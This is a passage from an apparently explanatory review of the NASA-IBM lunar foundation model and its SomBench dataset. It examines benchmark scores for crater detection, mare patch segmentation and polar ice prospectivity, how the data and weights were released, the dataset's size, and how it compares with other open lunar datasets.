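How the makers divided the 1,000 tiles could affect all the scores. The held-out group probably contains about nine map zones, covering about 3.7 million square kilometres. If the makers both chose and divided the tiles at random, about nine in ten test tiles would overlap at least one training tile. Every model would then have trained on some of the craters it was tested on. This wouldn't obviously favour the lunar model, but all the scores would overestimate performance on terrain outside the training data.

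Gaps in the catalogue could instead lower a model's score, because finding a real crater that is missing from the catalogue counts as an error. This is most likely for craters less than a kilometre wide, which the catalogue isn't meant to list completely.

### Fine craters labelled by hand

No existing catalogue covers craters a few metres wide, so the SomBench team made its own labels. They used Narrow Angle Camera images of six of the photometry sites, with incidence angles of about 50 to 80 degrees, and checked them against elevation models. People circled each crater, in two rounds of labelling for each study area. The team then merged the results and removed duplicates.

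The team labelled craters of every size in tiles marked "standard", but only craters at least 10 metres wide in tiles marked "large". A model that correctly finds a 6-metre crater in a "large" tile would therefore lose points, and Patil and colleagues warn users to allow for this.

The two papers describe this set very differently:

| | Dataset paper | Model paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 408 | 766 |
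| Labelled craters, including repeats | 57,611 | 97,104 |
| Training / validation / test tiles | 289 / 56 / 63 | 645 / 59 / 62 |
| Study areas per site | 5 to 9 | 4 to 6 |
| Width of a study area | 1,024 metres | 1,024 pixels |

The different widths may account for part of the gap. At 5 metres per pixel, the coarsest resolution in the set, an area 1,024 pixels wide spans more than 5 kilometres and yields many tiles. At the same resolution, an area 1,024 metres wide would be about 205 pixels wide, too small for one 256-pixel tile, so the description in metres can't be right for the coarsest images unless the team enlarged or padded them.

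Despite these differences, both papers report identical scores for ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B, including standard deviations to four decimal places. Two versions of the data would almost never produce such a match, so the scores must come from a single version, but neither paper specifies which. Counting the tiles in the download and rerunning at least one baseline would help anyone testing a new model check that its scores are comparable with the published ones.

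| Model | mAP | AP@50 | AP@75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.1552 ± 0.0086 | 0.4586 ± 0.0308 | 0.1090 ± 0.0146 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.1543 ± 0.0098 | 0.4416 ± 0.0496 | 0.1072 ± 0.0116 |
| DaViT | 0.1501 ± 0.0096 | 0.4620 ± 0.0265 | 0.0983 ± 0.0080 |
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.1460 ± 0.0264 | 0.4565 ± 0.0732 | 0.0953 ± 0.0318 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1411 ± 0.0036 | 0.4374 ± 0.0196 | 0.0895 ± 0.0055 |
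| Lunar model, frozen | 0.1295 ± 0.0038 | 0.4098 ± 0.0121 | 0.0756 ± 0.0040 |
| Untrained copy | 0.1274 ± 0.0151 | 0.3632 ± 0.0439 | 0.0818 ± 0.0139 |

No model is clearly best. SwinV2-B leads the LoRA version of the lunar model by 0.0009 in mAP, about a tenth of either model's standard deviation, and DaViT has the highest AP@50. IBM's claim of "comparable accuracy" is fair. With full fine-tuning, the lunar model's results varied so much that a single run could easily have ranked it first or near the bottom.

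The tie is a little disappointing, because the lunar model's pretraining almost certainly included photographs of some of these sites. Pretraining still seems to have helped, since both fine-tuned versions average higher than the untrained copy, but it helped no more than pretraining on everyday photographs helped SwinV2-B.

All the scores are low, partly because the task is hard. The tiles have four to five times as many labelled craters per pixel as the coarse tiles, and some of the images are blurry. Small boxes also leave little room for error. If a crater is 10 pixels wide, a box shifted by one pixel both horizontally and vertically has an IoU of only 0.68, below the 0.75 needed to count for AP@75.

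IBM Research also published an image in which the model picks out a new crater left by a SpaceX rocket crash. This shows a possible use, but one successful example is not enough to estimate how many new craters the model would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

### Irregular mare patches

In this test, a model classifies each pixel as inside or outside an irregular mare patch. Patil and colleagues describe the labels as manual. According to Fraccaro and colleagues, the labelling started from 2,623 outlines in a 2025 catalogue by H. I. Hargitai and P. Brož, and the team adjusted some of them by hand.

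The test set for irregular mare patches has 130 tiles, each 256 metres wide. The team left out about 100 outlines that were too large to fit in a tile, so the test doesn't cover the largest patches, which can be up to about 5 kilometres across.

The main measure is again IoU, here calculated from the pixels that the model and the label mark as part of a patch. If the two areas are equal in size, an IoU of 0.57 means that they share about 73% of their pixels. The papers also report the F1 score, but for this task it follows directly from the IoU:

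F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

It therefore provides no independent evidence about which model is better.

| Model | IoU |
|---|---|
| Lunar model, frozen | 0.5709 ± 0.0114 |
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.5693 ± 0.0114 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 0.5687 ± 0.0181 |
| DaViT | 0.5623 ± 0.0055 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.5593 ± 0.0137 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.5555 ± 0.0159 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4731 ± 0.0114 |
| ResNet-50 with random weights | 0.3496 ± 0.0323 |
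| Untrained copy | 0.3142 ± 0.0746 |

IBM says that the model captures the extent of these features 3% better than SwinV2-B. The closest match to that figure is the frozen version's lead of 2.8%, or 0.0154. This is slightly less than the standard deviation of SwinV2-B's runs, so it could easily be due to chance. ConvNeXt-V2, which IBM doesn't mention, comes within 0.4% of the frozen lunar model. Fraccaro and colleagues describe the top models as comparable.

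The test set has only ten tiles, covering about 0.66 square kilometres in total. An unusually good or bad result on one tile could change the ranking of the models, and repeating the training with new seeds wouldn't reveal this. Even a lead several times larger would need checking on more images.

The results do show that some kind of pretraining is essential when there are only 100 training tiles, since the two models with random weights did far worse than the rest. But pretraining on everyday photographs was about as useful as pretraining on lunar data. This weakens Fraccaro and colleagues' broader claim that the lunar model's gains are largest where labels are scarce. They base that claim on the coarse crater test, where even half the training data contains about 46,000 labelled craters.

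In the published examples, the lunar model tends to outline slightly larger areas than the other models. In one example, this let it find parts of a patch that the others missed. Elsewhere, the model could be marking ordinary ground as volcanic.

### Ice prospectivity near the poles

The labels in the polar set are scores from 0 to 1 for how favourable each place is to ice in roughly the top metre of soil. Nobody has drilled at these places to check the scores, which come from a method that Joshua Coyan and four colleagues published in 2025 for the planned landing site of VIPER, a NASA rover.

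The method combines eight maps: ice stability depth, maximum surface temperature, permanent shadow, distance to the nearest permanent shadow, density of shadowed ground nearby, slope, aspect and curvature (how the steepness of the ground changes). Fraccaro and colleagues call it a "knowledge-driven fuzzy overlay". In such a method, experts score each value on a map from 0 to 1 by how strongly it favours ice, then combine the scored maps with a fixed rule. A cold place in permanent shadow would typically score higher than a warm, sunlit one.

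The models in this test receive the same eight maps as input, so their task is to work out the experts' formula from examples. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the experts' map exactly, including any mistakes in it. Anyone with the eight maps and the formula could calculate that map directly, without an AI model. Patil and colleagues say the weights in the formula can change as measurements from the surface become available, which would also change the correct answers in this test.

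The main measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. Squaring gives large errors more weight. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors. Lower is better for both.

| Model | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.0293 ± 0.0013 | 0.0197 ± 0.0009 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.0330 ± 0.0005 | 0.0224 ± 0.0004 |
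| Lunar model, frozen | 0.0357 ± 0.0007 | 0.0246 ± 0.0005 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.0377 ± 0.0004 | 0.0256 ± 0.0003 |
| Untrained copy | 0.0397 ± 0.0004 | 0.0271 ± 0.0003 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 0.0439 ± 0.0008 | 0.0298 ± 0.0006 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.0442 ± 0.0008 | 0.0301 ± 0.0005 |
| DaViT | 0.0469 ± 0.0007 | 0.0321 ± 0.0005 |
| ResNet-50 with random weights | 0.0695 ± 0.0007 | 0.0495 ± 0.0005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0788 ± 0.0004 | 0.0568 ± 0.0004 |
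| ViT | 0.0917 ± 0.0009 | 0.0674 ± 0.0007 |

On the ice test, the lunar model's RMSE is 22% lower than SwinV2-B's, as IBM reports. Its mean absolute error is 23% lower. The difference between the models is far larger than the variation between runs. The 23% is probably the source of the "up to 23%" in the announcement's headline claim, which covers ice, craters and volcanic formations together, but the figure matches only the ice test.

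The models in this test receive eight processed maps, one of which already gives the depth at which ice would be stable. IBM Research's description of the test as identifying "from an unfamiliar image whether a dark polar crater might contain ice" is therefore misleading. A lower error in this test doesn't mean that the model is 22% better at finding ice.

All the leading models reproduced the formula well. Judging from the published results, always guessing the average score would give an RMSE of about 0.27. SwinV2-B's error is about a seventh of that, so the 22% improvement is on a small error.

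The untrained copy of the lunar model beats every model pretrained on photographs except SwinV2-B. Fraccaro and colleagues conclude that part of the lunar model's advantage comes from its design, which processes each map separately before combining them. The comparison models receive all the maps stacked together, like extra colours in a photograph. Pretraining lowers the lunar model's error by another 26%, from 0.0397 to 0.0293.

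Pretraining on photographs seems to have helped little in this test and may even have hurt, since ResNet-50 did better with random weights than with its ImageNet weights. These baselines are therefore a weaker comparison here than in the crater tests, where the input is a photograph.

The dataset paper describes the design of the baselines differently from the model paper. Patil and colleagues say that their ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B combined the features of the different maps at a later stage, in a "multimodal fusion decoder". They report the same scores as the model paper, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. If the baselines did process the maps separately, their design was less of a handicap than the model paper suggests.

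The patch counts are also inconsistent. Patil and colleagues give a total of 162, but their three groups add up to 157. The groups in the model paper add up to 156, with one fewer validation patch. Both papers give 25 test patches, so the difference shouldn't affect the scores much.

More importantly, those 25 test patches probably border or overlap training patches, because each patch is about 61 kilometres wide and 157 of them have a combined area slightly larger than all the ground within 10 degrees of the two poles. The lunar model's pretraining therefore probably also included terrain from some of the test patches, although not their ice scores.

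### Predicting ice prospectivity from fewer maps

A further experiment tested how well the formula can be approximated when some of its inputs are missing. Fraccaro and colleagues started with slope and aspect, the only two of the eight that the lunar model had processed as images during pretraining. They then added the other maps one at a time, in an order based on scientists' priorities, and retrained the lunar model and ConvNeXt at each step. The results are averages over three runs:

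| Maps available | Lunar model, RMSE | ConvNeXt, RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Slope and aspect | 0.1981 | 0.2083 |
| + ice stability depth | 0.0434 | 0.0614 |
| + maximum temperature | 0.0412 | 0.0522 |
| + permanent shadow | 0.0393 | 0.0513 |
| + shadow density | 0.0403 | 0.0509 |
| + distance to shadow | 0.0398 | 0.0517 |
| + curvature | 0.0288 | 0.0437 |

With only three maps, the lunar model did as well as ConvNeXt with all eight. This could be useful where some maps are unavailable. But the experiment didn't include SwinV2-B, the strongest baseline. With all eight maps, SwinV2-B had an RMSE of 0.0377 in the main test, better than the lunar model's with seven.

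The table also shows that adding ice stability depth as an input reduced the lunar model's error by 78% and ConvNeXt's by 71%. Both models were largely learning how the experts had converted that depth into a score.

The three shadow maps made little difference, probably because they overlap with information the models already had. Permanently shadowed ground is cold, so the temperature and ice depth maps already show much of it, and one of the three shadow maps is enough to calculate the other two. Curvature reduced the lunar model's error by 28%, even though the team added it last. These gains depend on the order in which the team added the maps, so they don't rank the maps by importance to the formula or to real ice.

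### Choosing how to adapt the model

The best way to adapt the lunar model varied by task. LoRA scored highest on coarse craters with all the training data. On fine craters, it had the highest mAP of the lunar model's versions and varied much less between runs than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was clearly best for ice prospectivity. The frozen model had the highest average on irregular mare patches, but on coarse craters it did worse than even a ResNet-50 with random weights.

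Fraccaro and colleagues recommend LoRA as the default and suggest testing a frozen model before relying on it. They also say full fine-tuning performs slightly better on irregular mare patches, but their scores are too close to support this.

IBM Research says that the team fine-tuned the model with LoRA, leaving 90% of its weights frozen, and then gives gains over SwinV2-B of 22% for ice and 3% for irregular mare patches. Those gains come from full fine-tuning. With LoRA, they are 12% and less than 1%. Only the crater gain, nearly 19%, is the same with both methods.

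IBM also claims "greater efficiency and lower fine-tuning costs" than SwinV2-B, but neither paper compares the two models' training time, memory use or cost. LoRA adjusts far fewer weights, which usually saves memory during training. However, the full model still has to process every image, and the team used the more demanding 8-pixel patches in these tests.

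## How the data, weights and code were published

Anyone who wants to check the test scores or adapt the model needs the labelled sets, the weights and the fine-tuning code. Repeating the whole project would also take the original observations, the processed tiles, the training settings and the programs that built the tiles. IBM calls the release open source, but some of these parts are much easier to get than others:

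| Part | Where to find it | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Original observations | NASA's Planetary Data System and related mission archives | none named in the papers |
| Pretraining corpus | public storage on Amazon | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 |
| Labelled test sets | Hugging Face | none named in the papers |
| Model weights | Hugging Face | none named in the papers; probably Apache 2.0 |
| Pretraining settings | with the weights | as for the weights |
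| Fine-tuning code | GitHub, and possibly Hugging Face | none named in the papers |
| Code that built the dataset | no location given | none named in the papers |

Hugging Face is a website where researchers share AI models and datasets, and GitHub is a similar site for program code.

### Hosting and licences

The original observations were public long before this project. Each row of SomBench's catalogue gives the archive's ID for the photograph the tile was made from, so a researcher can look up the uncalibrated original. These IDs partly make up for the missing list of selected images, because they identify every photograph that produced a tile, but they don't identify the roughly 10,000 Narrow Angle Camera images that the team selected and then left out of the corpus.

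The access section of Patil and colleagues' paper gives a location only for the labelled sets. NASA's entry in Amazon's registry of open data gives the location of the corpus. The files are in a storage bucket called nasa-lunar-fm-bench, and anyone can list and download them without an Amazon account. The Creative Commons licence lets people copy, change and sell the data if they credit the source and indicate any changes.

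The labelled sets are in a Hugging Face collection under the account nasa-ibm-ai4science. Many of the labels build on other people's work, such as the Robbins crater catalogue and the 2025 catalogue of irregular mare patches. Anyone planning to republish the labels should therefore check the terms on each set's Hugging Face page, and perhaps those of the original catalogue too.

The weights are also on Hugging Face, as Engadget and Stanciuc reported at the release. Fraccaro and colleagues don't name a licence for them, but Surya, the model of the Sun from the same account, is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to the page where the user blumenstiel posted *Adding TerraTorch library*. That licence allows commercial use and modification, and covers any patents contributors hold on their contributions. The lunar weights may well have the same terms, but a company building a product on them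 would need to confirm this on the model's own page.

Fraccaro and colleagues warn against treating generated maps as scientific data and say that the model can't replace instruments or precise positioning. Patil and colleagues caution that a difference between two layers doesn't show that the ground changed, unless the source product was made to record change. They also recommend scoring methods that suit rare features. If irregular mare patches covered 1% of an area, for example, a model that marked no patches would still classify 99% of the pixels correctly.

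### Which code is public

The team fine-tuned the model with TerraTorch, a toolkit for adapting such models. According to the paper that introduced it, *TerraTorch* (2025), users can combine a pretrained model with a component for a specific task, such as outlining features, by editing a settings file instead of writing a program. The toolkit is free under the Apache 2.0 license and installs with a single command.

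TerraTorch alone isn't enough to repeat the lunar tests. Fraccaro and colleagues wrote an additional module that loads the labelled sets, connects the lunar model to TerraTorch, accepts new kinds of input map and changes the patch size. They say this code is on GitHub, along with the settings for each test, but they don't give an address in the text of their paper. Their reference for SomBench instead lists the fine-tuning code as part of the Hugging Face collection, "to be released upon publication", so the collection is the best place to start looking.

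Patil and colleagues also refer to "released weights" for their two comparison models, ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B. An outside group could use these weights to check the models' scores without retraining. This would help with the small-crater set, for which the two papers give different numbers of tiles.

Repeating the pretraining would be harder. The settings file records how the team trained the main model, and an appendix lists the number of processors, passes through the data and learning rate for each of the nine tokenisers. But Fraccaro and colleagues list only the pretrained model, the fine-tuning code and the data as released. They don't mention the pretraining code or say whether the tokenisers come with the model. Fine-tuning can work directly from pixels, so most users won't need the tokenisers, but generating images requires their decoders.

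The code that built the dataset is the least accessible part. Patil and colleagues describe its rules in detail and name the public software they used to calibrate and project the photographs, but they don't say where to find their own programs. A skilled group could write replacements from the published description, but would have to guess the details it leaves out. Without the original code, outsiders also can't easily tell whether an oddity in the data, such as the missing rock maps in most fine tiles, comes from the source or from a programming error.

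### One file for each layer and tile

SomBench stores each layer of each tile in its own netCDF file. NetCDF is a common scientific format that keeps an array of numbers together with a description of them. Each file contains:

- the values, under names such as "olivine", "Aspect_sin" or a wavelength in nanometres
- the map coordinates of every row and column of pixels
- the map projection, the pixel size and a list of the names

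Each file can be understood on its own, outside the dataset. The files use lossless Bitshuffle with LZ4 compression, which some ordinary netCDF programs can't read without an add-on, such as hdf5plugin for Python.

Each layer has its own folder, and the files for one tile have the same name in every folder, so a program can match a photograph to its titanium map by filename. The name consists of the photograph's ID and the tile's position in the photograph. If a name ends in "r512_c240", the tile starts 512 pixels down and 240 pixels across.

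The dataset contains 43,236,036 files. Every tile has a file of lighting and position data, and every coarse tile also has a file of crater labels from the Robbins catalogue. With these included, the published counts for individual layers add up to exactly the total. The labelled set of larger craters uses 1,000 coarse tiles, which leaves another 962,609 for researchers who want more examples. Many of those show the same craters again under different light, and anyone who trains on them should leave out tiles from the test zones.

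The catalogue consists of two Parquet tables, one for each track, with one row per tile. The columns give the tile's corners and map zone, the angles of the sunlight and the camera, the path to each layer's file, the fraction of each layer that is empty, and whether the tile belongs to training, validation or test. Parquet stores each column separately, so a program can read only the columns it needs.

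### Choosing a small subset

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model to estimate how deep stable ice would lie near the poles from photographs, heights and average sunlight. The catalogue makes it possible to choose the tiles before downloading any images:

1. Download the coarse track's table, WAC_LowRes.parquet, which has 963,609 rows.
2. Keep the rows whose LTM_CODE stands for one of the two polar grids. This leaves the 6,871 tiles that have polar layers.
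3. Use the DATASET column to set aside the test tiles for the final evaluation.
4. Remove tiles with large gaps. The column WAC_VIS_FRACTION_NULL gives the empty fraction of the photograph, and similar columns cover the other layers. A limit of 0.2 would remove any tile with more than a fifth of a layer missing.
5. Compare the corner coordinates to find tiles that overlap heavily. From each group, keep the one with the smallest incidence angle, because a higher Sun leaves less ground in shadow.
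6. Read the file paths from the columns WAC_VIS_TILE, DTM_TILE, AVG_ILLUM_TILE and DICE_TILE (DICE is the ice stability layer), and download only those files.

Rejecting every photograph with an incidence angle above 85 degrees would make the fifth step simpler, but it would remove most photographs of the ground that matters most for ice. Within about 3.5 degrees of either pole, the incidence angle never falls below 85 degrees, because the Sun never rises more than 5 degrees above the horizon.

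The area beyond 80 degrees latitude equals about 220 coarse tiles. Allowing for some overlap, the researcher might end up with 300. If each value takes four bytes, the four layers come to about 9 megabytes per tile before compression:

| Selection | Files | Size before compression |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,871 polar tiles, four layers | 27,484 | 62 GB |
| 300 polar tiles, four layers | 1,200 | 2.7 GB |

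On a connection of 100 megabits per second, the smaller selection would take less than four minutes to download.

### Why the reported sizes differ

Patil and colleagues give the size of the corpus as 42.48 terabytes (TB), while Fraccaro and colleagues give about 53 TB. Both papers report the same number of tiles and about 43 million files, so the 10 TB difference probably doesn't come from extra data.

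The file format is a more likely reason. Fraccaro and colleagues describe compressed arrays for NumPy, a Python library, packed into larger archives that a training program can read quickly. Patil and colleagues describe separate netCDF files. The team may have trained on one copy and published another, and the two formats could compress the same numbers differently. If so, anyone repeating the pretraining would have to repack the public files or write new code to load them.

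Users may also come across a figure of about 39 TB, which is probably the dataset paper's 42.48 TB in different units. A terabyte is 10¹² bytes, but some software counts in units of 2⁴⁰ bytes, which are 10% larger, so 42.48 TB becomes 38.6.

Only the model paper gives a size for each track, and the two could hardly be less alike:

| | Coarse track | Fine track |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | 51.4 TB | 1.6 TB |
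| Files | 21,473,477 | 21,762,559 |
| Average size of a file | 2.4 MB | 74 kB |
| Average size of a tile with all its layers | 53 MB | 1.6 MB |

The coarse track is so much larger because its tiles cover more ground, so most maps have far more pixels in each tile.

Most of the data volume consists of repeated copies. At four bytes per value, the coarse track would take up about 60 TB before compression. Kaguya's 15 mineral and reflectance maps would account for about 36 TB of that, although the NASA-IBM model doesn't seem to have used them. Storing all 15 once, each for the whole area it covers, would take only about half a terabyte. Patil and colleagues accept the duplication because cutting the maps separately for each tile aligns them with that tile's pixel grid.

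Because SomBench is large, it is worth downloading mainly for people who want many photographs of the same ground, each with matching maps. Someone who needs only the finished maps would do better to get them from the original archives.

### What a small group can use

Downloading 42.48 TB would take 39 days at 100 megabits per second, or four days at 1 gigabit per second. Storing the files would require three 20 TB hard drives, which would not have room for a full backup. This is inconvenient but possible for a university department with a fast network, and hardly practical for a single researcher.

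The fine track would fit on one ordinary drive, but its many small files could make it slow to download. Transferring 1.6 TB at 100 megabits per second takes a day and a half. If a program requested the files one at a time and each request added a twentieth of a second, the requests would add more than 12 days. Requesting many files at once would shorten the delay, as would leaving out layers that have only one or a few pixels per tile.

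A group can also rent computers in us-west-2, the Amazon region that holds the bucket, and process the files there. It would then pay for computing time but need to download only its results.

Most people who want to use the model don't need the corpus. At four bytes per value, the four labelled sets together take up less than 9 gigabytes before compression, and nearly all of that is the set of larger craters. The model's encoder, with about 85 million weights, would add about 340 megabytes at the same precision. All of this would fit on a laptop, although fine-tuning would be much faster with a graphics processor.

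For small groups, the release is most useful for fine-tuning. They can test the model on a new task with a few gigabytes of data, but only a well-equipped group could check how pretraining on different layers or tiles would change the results. The licence allows researchers to use the dataset to make their own models, as Engadget reported, but pretraining at full scale also requires a lot of storage and computing power.

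### The new name and the final version

NASA's registry lists the dataset as "NASA Lunar FM Bench" (FM stands for foundation model), "formerly known as SomBench". Both papers, the Hugging Face collection and the registry's web address still use the old name, so researchers should search for both names and give both when they cite the data.

The new name could also mislead readers, because a benchmark is usually a set of tests, but the registry entry links to the Hugging Face page for the pretraining data. That data is far larger than the four test sets.

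The entry lists this as the final version of the dataset. This makes models trained in different years easier to compare, because they can all use the same files. However, the two photometry sites released too late for inclusion will probably stay out, as will newer photographs from the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, and known inconsistencies may remain. Users can subscribe to automatic notifications of new files in the bucket, so they would find out if NASA changed its plans.

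The registry describes the data on Amazon as final. The labelled sets and weights on Hugging Face could still change, and the site keeps a history of changes to each one. Researchers who report a score should therefore record which versions of the labelled sets and weights they used.

No outside group seems to have published a study using the dataset or the weights by early December 2026, less than three months after the release. All the scores published so far come from the team that built the dataset and the model. The registry invites users to describe their projects, but its entry listed none at the time of the release. On their Hugging Face page, NASA and IBM also ask people with unusual uses for their models to contact them.

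## How the dataset compares with other open lunar datasets

By July 2026, two months before SomBench came out, two research groups had reported that unified lunar datasets suitable for modern machine learning were public. IBM's announcement said that no such dataset existed and called SomBench "the first open-source lunar dataset of its kind". TechRadar's *IBM is launching a new open source AI model* repeated the claim as fact. Patil and colleagues cite one of the earlier datasets shortly after writing that "no unified, co-registered dataset exists". SomBench does seem to be the first to combine metre-scale photographs with maps of the whole Moon.

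### What was already public

LunarChips is the dataset behind the foundation model LunarFM, which Trillium Technologies announced on 14 January with partners that included the Luxembourg Space Agency (*Talking to the Moon*, 2026). The dataset has 18 channels, each a single map, from six instruments on three missions (Girona-Mata, Gawlikowski and colleagues, *LunarFM*, 2026). Seven channels are colours from the Wide Angle Camera, four describe gravity, three come from Diviner, two from radar and one from the laser altimeter. The last is a brightness map from Clementine, a US orbiter that mapped the Moon in 1994.

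The team cut these maps into 201,600 chips, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, between 70° south and 70° north. Every chip is about 15 kilometres tall, but the width decreases from 15 kilometres at the equator to 5 kilometres at 70 degrees. The model takes each chip at 112 by 112 pixels, or about 135 metres per pixel at the equator, and turns it into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that summarises all 18 channels. At four bytes per number, the embeddings for all the chips take up only about 620 megabytes.

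In January, researchers could only request early access. Trillium planned the public release for 4–7 May, but Girona-Mata, Goski and colleagues still promised it "in the near future" in *LunarFM*, their workshop abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The July paper gives a web address for all the code and data. The exact release date is unclear, but it was probably at least two months before SomBench's.

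Patil and colleagues cite the Moonstone dataset, in which Prasad and Mazumder (2026) put 28 channels from five missions on one global grid with 128 pixels per degree. A degree of latitude spans 30.3 kilometres, so each pixel covers 237 metres from north to south. Its east-west width shrinks from 237 metres at the equator to 21 metres at 85 degrees latitude. The Moonstone data page provides each channel as a separate map file, so users can take only those they need. Prasad and Mazumder also published the whole 15-step program that built the dataset, while SomBench's makers do not say where to find theirs.

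LUCID, a dataset of lunar images and text, appeared in March 2026. Inal, Navard and Yilmaz (2026) used it in *LLaVA-LE* to train a model that answers questions about lunar photographs. The dataset has 96,000 images at 125 metres per pixel and 81,000 question-and-answer pairs. Each image covers 784 square kilometres, so their combined area is about twice the Moon's surface and many must overlap. GPT-5.1, a language model, wrote the captions from the photographs and matching maps of slope and gravity, then turned some of them into questions and answers, so the text is not a substitute for geologists' labels.

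| Dataset | Missions | Channels | Finest pixels | Size | Labels | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SomBench | Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LRO), Kaguya, GRAIL, Lunar Prospector | 32 layers, or about 136 single images and maps | 1 m | 42.48 TB | craters, irregular mare patches, ice prospectivity | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 for the corpus |
| Moonstone | LRO, Chandrayaan-1, GRAIL, Lunar Prospector, Clementine | 28 | 237 m | 281 GB | geologic units and ages, iron and titanium, temperature, lava plains, craters over 10 km | none named in the paper |
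| LunarChips | LRO, GRAIL, Clementine | 18 | about 135 m as the model receives them | about 180 GB before compression, at that pixel size | geologic units, chemical composition, craters | none named in the paper |
| LUCID | LRO, with GRAIL used for captions | 1, plus text | 125 m | 96,000 images | machine-written captions and answers | see its code repository |

SomBench's 32 channels are whole layers, some of which contain several images. Prasad and Mazumder count each image as a separate channel, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Counted their way, SomBench would have about 136 channels, 72 of them temperature maps.

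### Which claims to be first hold up

Each of these teams says its work is the first of its kind. Inal and colleagues call LUCID the first public dataset for "multi-modal lunar surface analysis", and Prasad and Mazumder call Moonstone the first benchmark for lunar foundation models that use several kinds of data. The claims are partly compatible because each team defines its category differently.

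The public datasets LunarChips and Moonstone both aligned maps from several lunar instruments before SomBench did. IBM's claim that SomBench was first is easier to defend if "multi-resolution", a word in its announcement, means keeping data at very different pixel sizes. Patil and colleagues make the claim without that qualification, and Moonstone is a counterexample.

The first model trained on such data is harder to identify. The 2025 abstract *Soma Foundation Model for Multi-Modal Lunar Science Using LRO Datasets* apparently describes an early version of the NASA-IBM model. It predates LunarFM's announcement, but LunarFM seems to have become available to the public first. Girona-Mata and colleagues also cite a 2025 model by Tom Sander and three colleagues, which was trained on photographs, elevation, surface brightness and the direction the ground faces. IBM accurately calls its model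 "one of the first publicly available" foundation models for exploring the Moon.

The claim about metre-scale images is much better supported. None of the other datasets in the table has pixels finer than 100 metres. Sander's group used Narrow Angle Camera images, but Fraccaro and colleagues say these showed only a handful of Apollo sites. SomBench attaches global maps to a million metre-scale tiles. IBM Research's *NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model* claims only that this is the first AI model to combine different kinds of data, viewing angles and spatial scales, which is a narrower claim than the announcement's. This narrower claim seems fair, although most of the maps reach the model only as averages.

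Fraccaro and colleagues say no earlier lunar dataset combined aligned layers, two spatial scales and a geographic split between training and test areas. LunarChips already had aligned layers and a geographic split, so the claim depends on the two scales.

Trillium's LunarFM is unrelated to the NASA-IBM project and to SomBench, but the names are easy to confuse. The abstract *From Orbits to Insights* uses "LunarFM" for the NASA-IBM project, and NASA now calls SomBench "NASA Lunar FM Bench".

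### What the 150-fold difference in volume contains

Patil and colleagues write that SomBench has more than 150 times the data volume of Moonstone. The ratio is correct, but both totals include repeated data. SomBench stores the maps of an area again for every photograph of that area. Moonstone's 281 GB include 72 GB of maps, 115 GB of the same maps rescaled for training and 57 GB of the same maps cut into patches. Extra files such as masks may account for the remaining 37 GB.

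A fairer comparison counts each map once. These estimates use the published pixel sizes, coverage and tile counts, at four bytes per value before compression:

| Content | With the repeats | With each map stored once |
|---|---|---|
| SomBench: finished maps | about 55 TB | about 0.8 TB |
| SomBench: photographs | about 6.2 TB | about 6.2 TB |
| SomBench: fine elevation, slope and aspect | about 0.5 TB | at most 0.5 TB |
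| Moonstone: all 28 channels | about 0.36 TB | about 0.12 TB |

By this count, SomBench is about 60 times as large as Moonstone, but its finished maps are only about seven times as large. Photographs make up most of the difference. Much of the extra information in them is about how the same ground looks under different light, which is valuable for studying shadows but of little use for mapping iron.

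Moonstone contains less detail than even its 0.12 TB suggests. Its grid has 57% more pixels than a grid of equal-sized pixels would need, because its pixels crowd together near the poles. For the iron and titanium maps, Prasad and Mazumder interpolated 11,306 measurements with a true resolution of about 60 kilometres onto the 237-metre grid.

### Fair tests and circular ones

SomBench separates its test areas from its pretraining data more carefully than Moonstone does. Prasad and Mazumder pretrained their model on random squares from the whole map, including the areas in their test set. They also split the labelled patches into training and test sets at random, so a test patch often has training patches next to it. In a stricter experiment, they trained on labels from within 60 degrees of the equator and tested on patches between 70 and 80 degrees latitude. The model's accuracy at identifying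 a patch's main geologic unit fell from 56.3% to 51.2%.

Girona-Mata and colleagues found a much larger drop on a similar task. With their usual split of the Moon into diagonal bands, a simple classifier trained on LunarFM's embeddings named the right unit 33.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 19.8% when they held out the easternmost fifth of the Moon, and to 14.6% when they held out the northernmost fifth of latitudes. Scores on SomBench's narrow test zones could likewise overstate performance in a whole unfamiliar region.

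Some of the published tests are also partly circular. Moonstone uses its iron and titanium maps both as input channels and as the correct answers in one of its tasks. Prasad and Mazumder say they removed the temperature channels when the model had to predict temperature, but they don't mention doing the same for iron and titanium. The high score on the iron and titanium task (an R² of 0.924, where 1 is perfect) is therefore weak evidence.

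LunarFM's titanium test has a similar problem, because the titanium map it uses comes from two Wide Angle Camera colours that are also among LunarFM's inputs. When a simple model was trained on ten chips chosen using expert knowledge, its predictions had a correlation of 0.784 with the map. With ten random chips, the correlation averaged 0.653 and varied far more between runs. The test shows that the embeddings preserve the information in those colours in a convenient form, but it doesn't show that LunarFM can find titanium independently.

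Moonstone's experiments provide evidence that combining instruments helps, which the NASA-IBM tests leave unresolved. With its pretrained weights frozen, the model identified the correct geologic unit for 52.4% of patches when it used all seven groups of channels. A version limited to the surface group (a photographic mosaic, elevation, slope and roughness) was correct for 41.5%. Both figures come from the random split, so the gap between them is more informative than the scores.

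Prasad and Mazumder also fine-tuned the Earth version of TerraMind, the design behind the NASA-IBM model, on lunar data. It scored 41.6%, barely more than a model with no pretraining (40.1%). This supports Fraccaro and colleagues' decision to train from scratch. Fraccaro and colleagues didn't compare their model with LunarFM or Moonstone's model, and the test tasks differ, so the published scores can't be used to rank the three.

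### Instruments that SomBench leaves out

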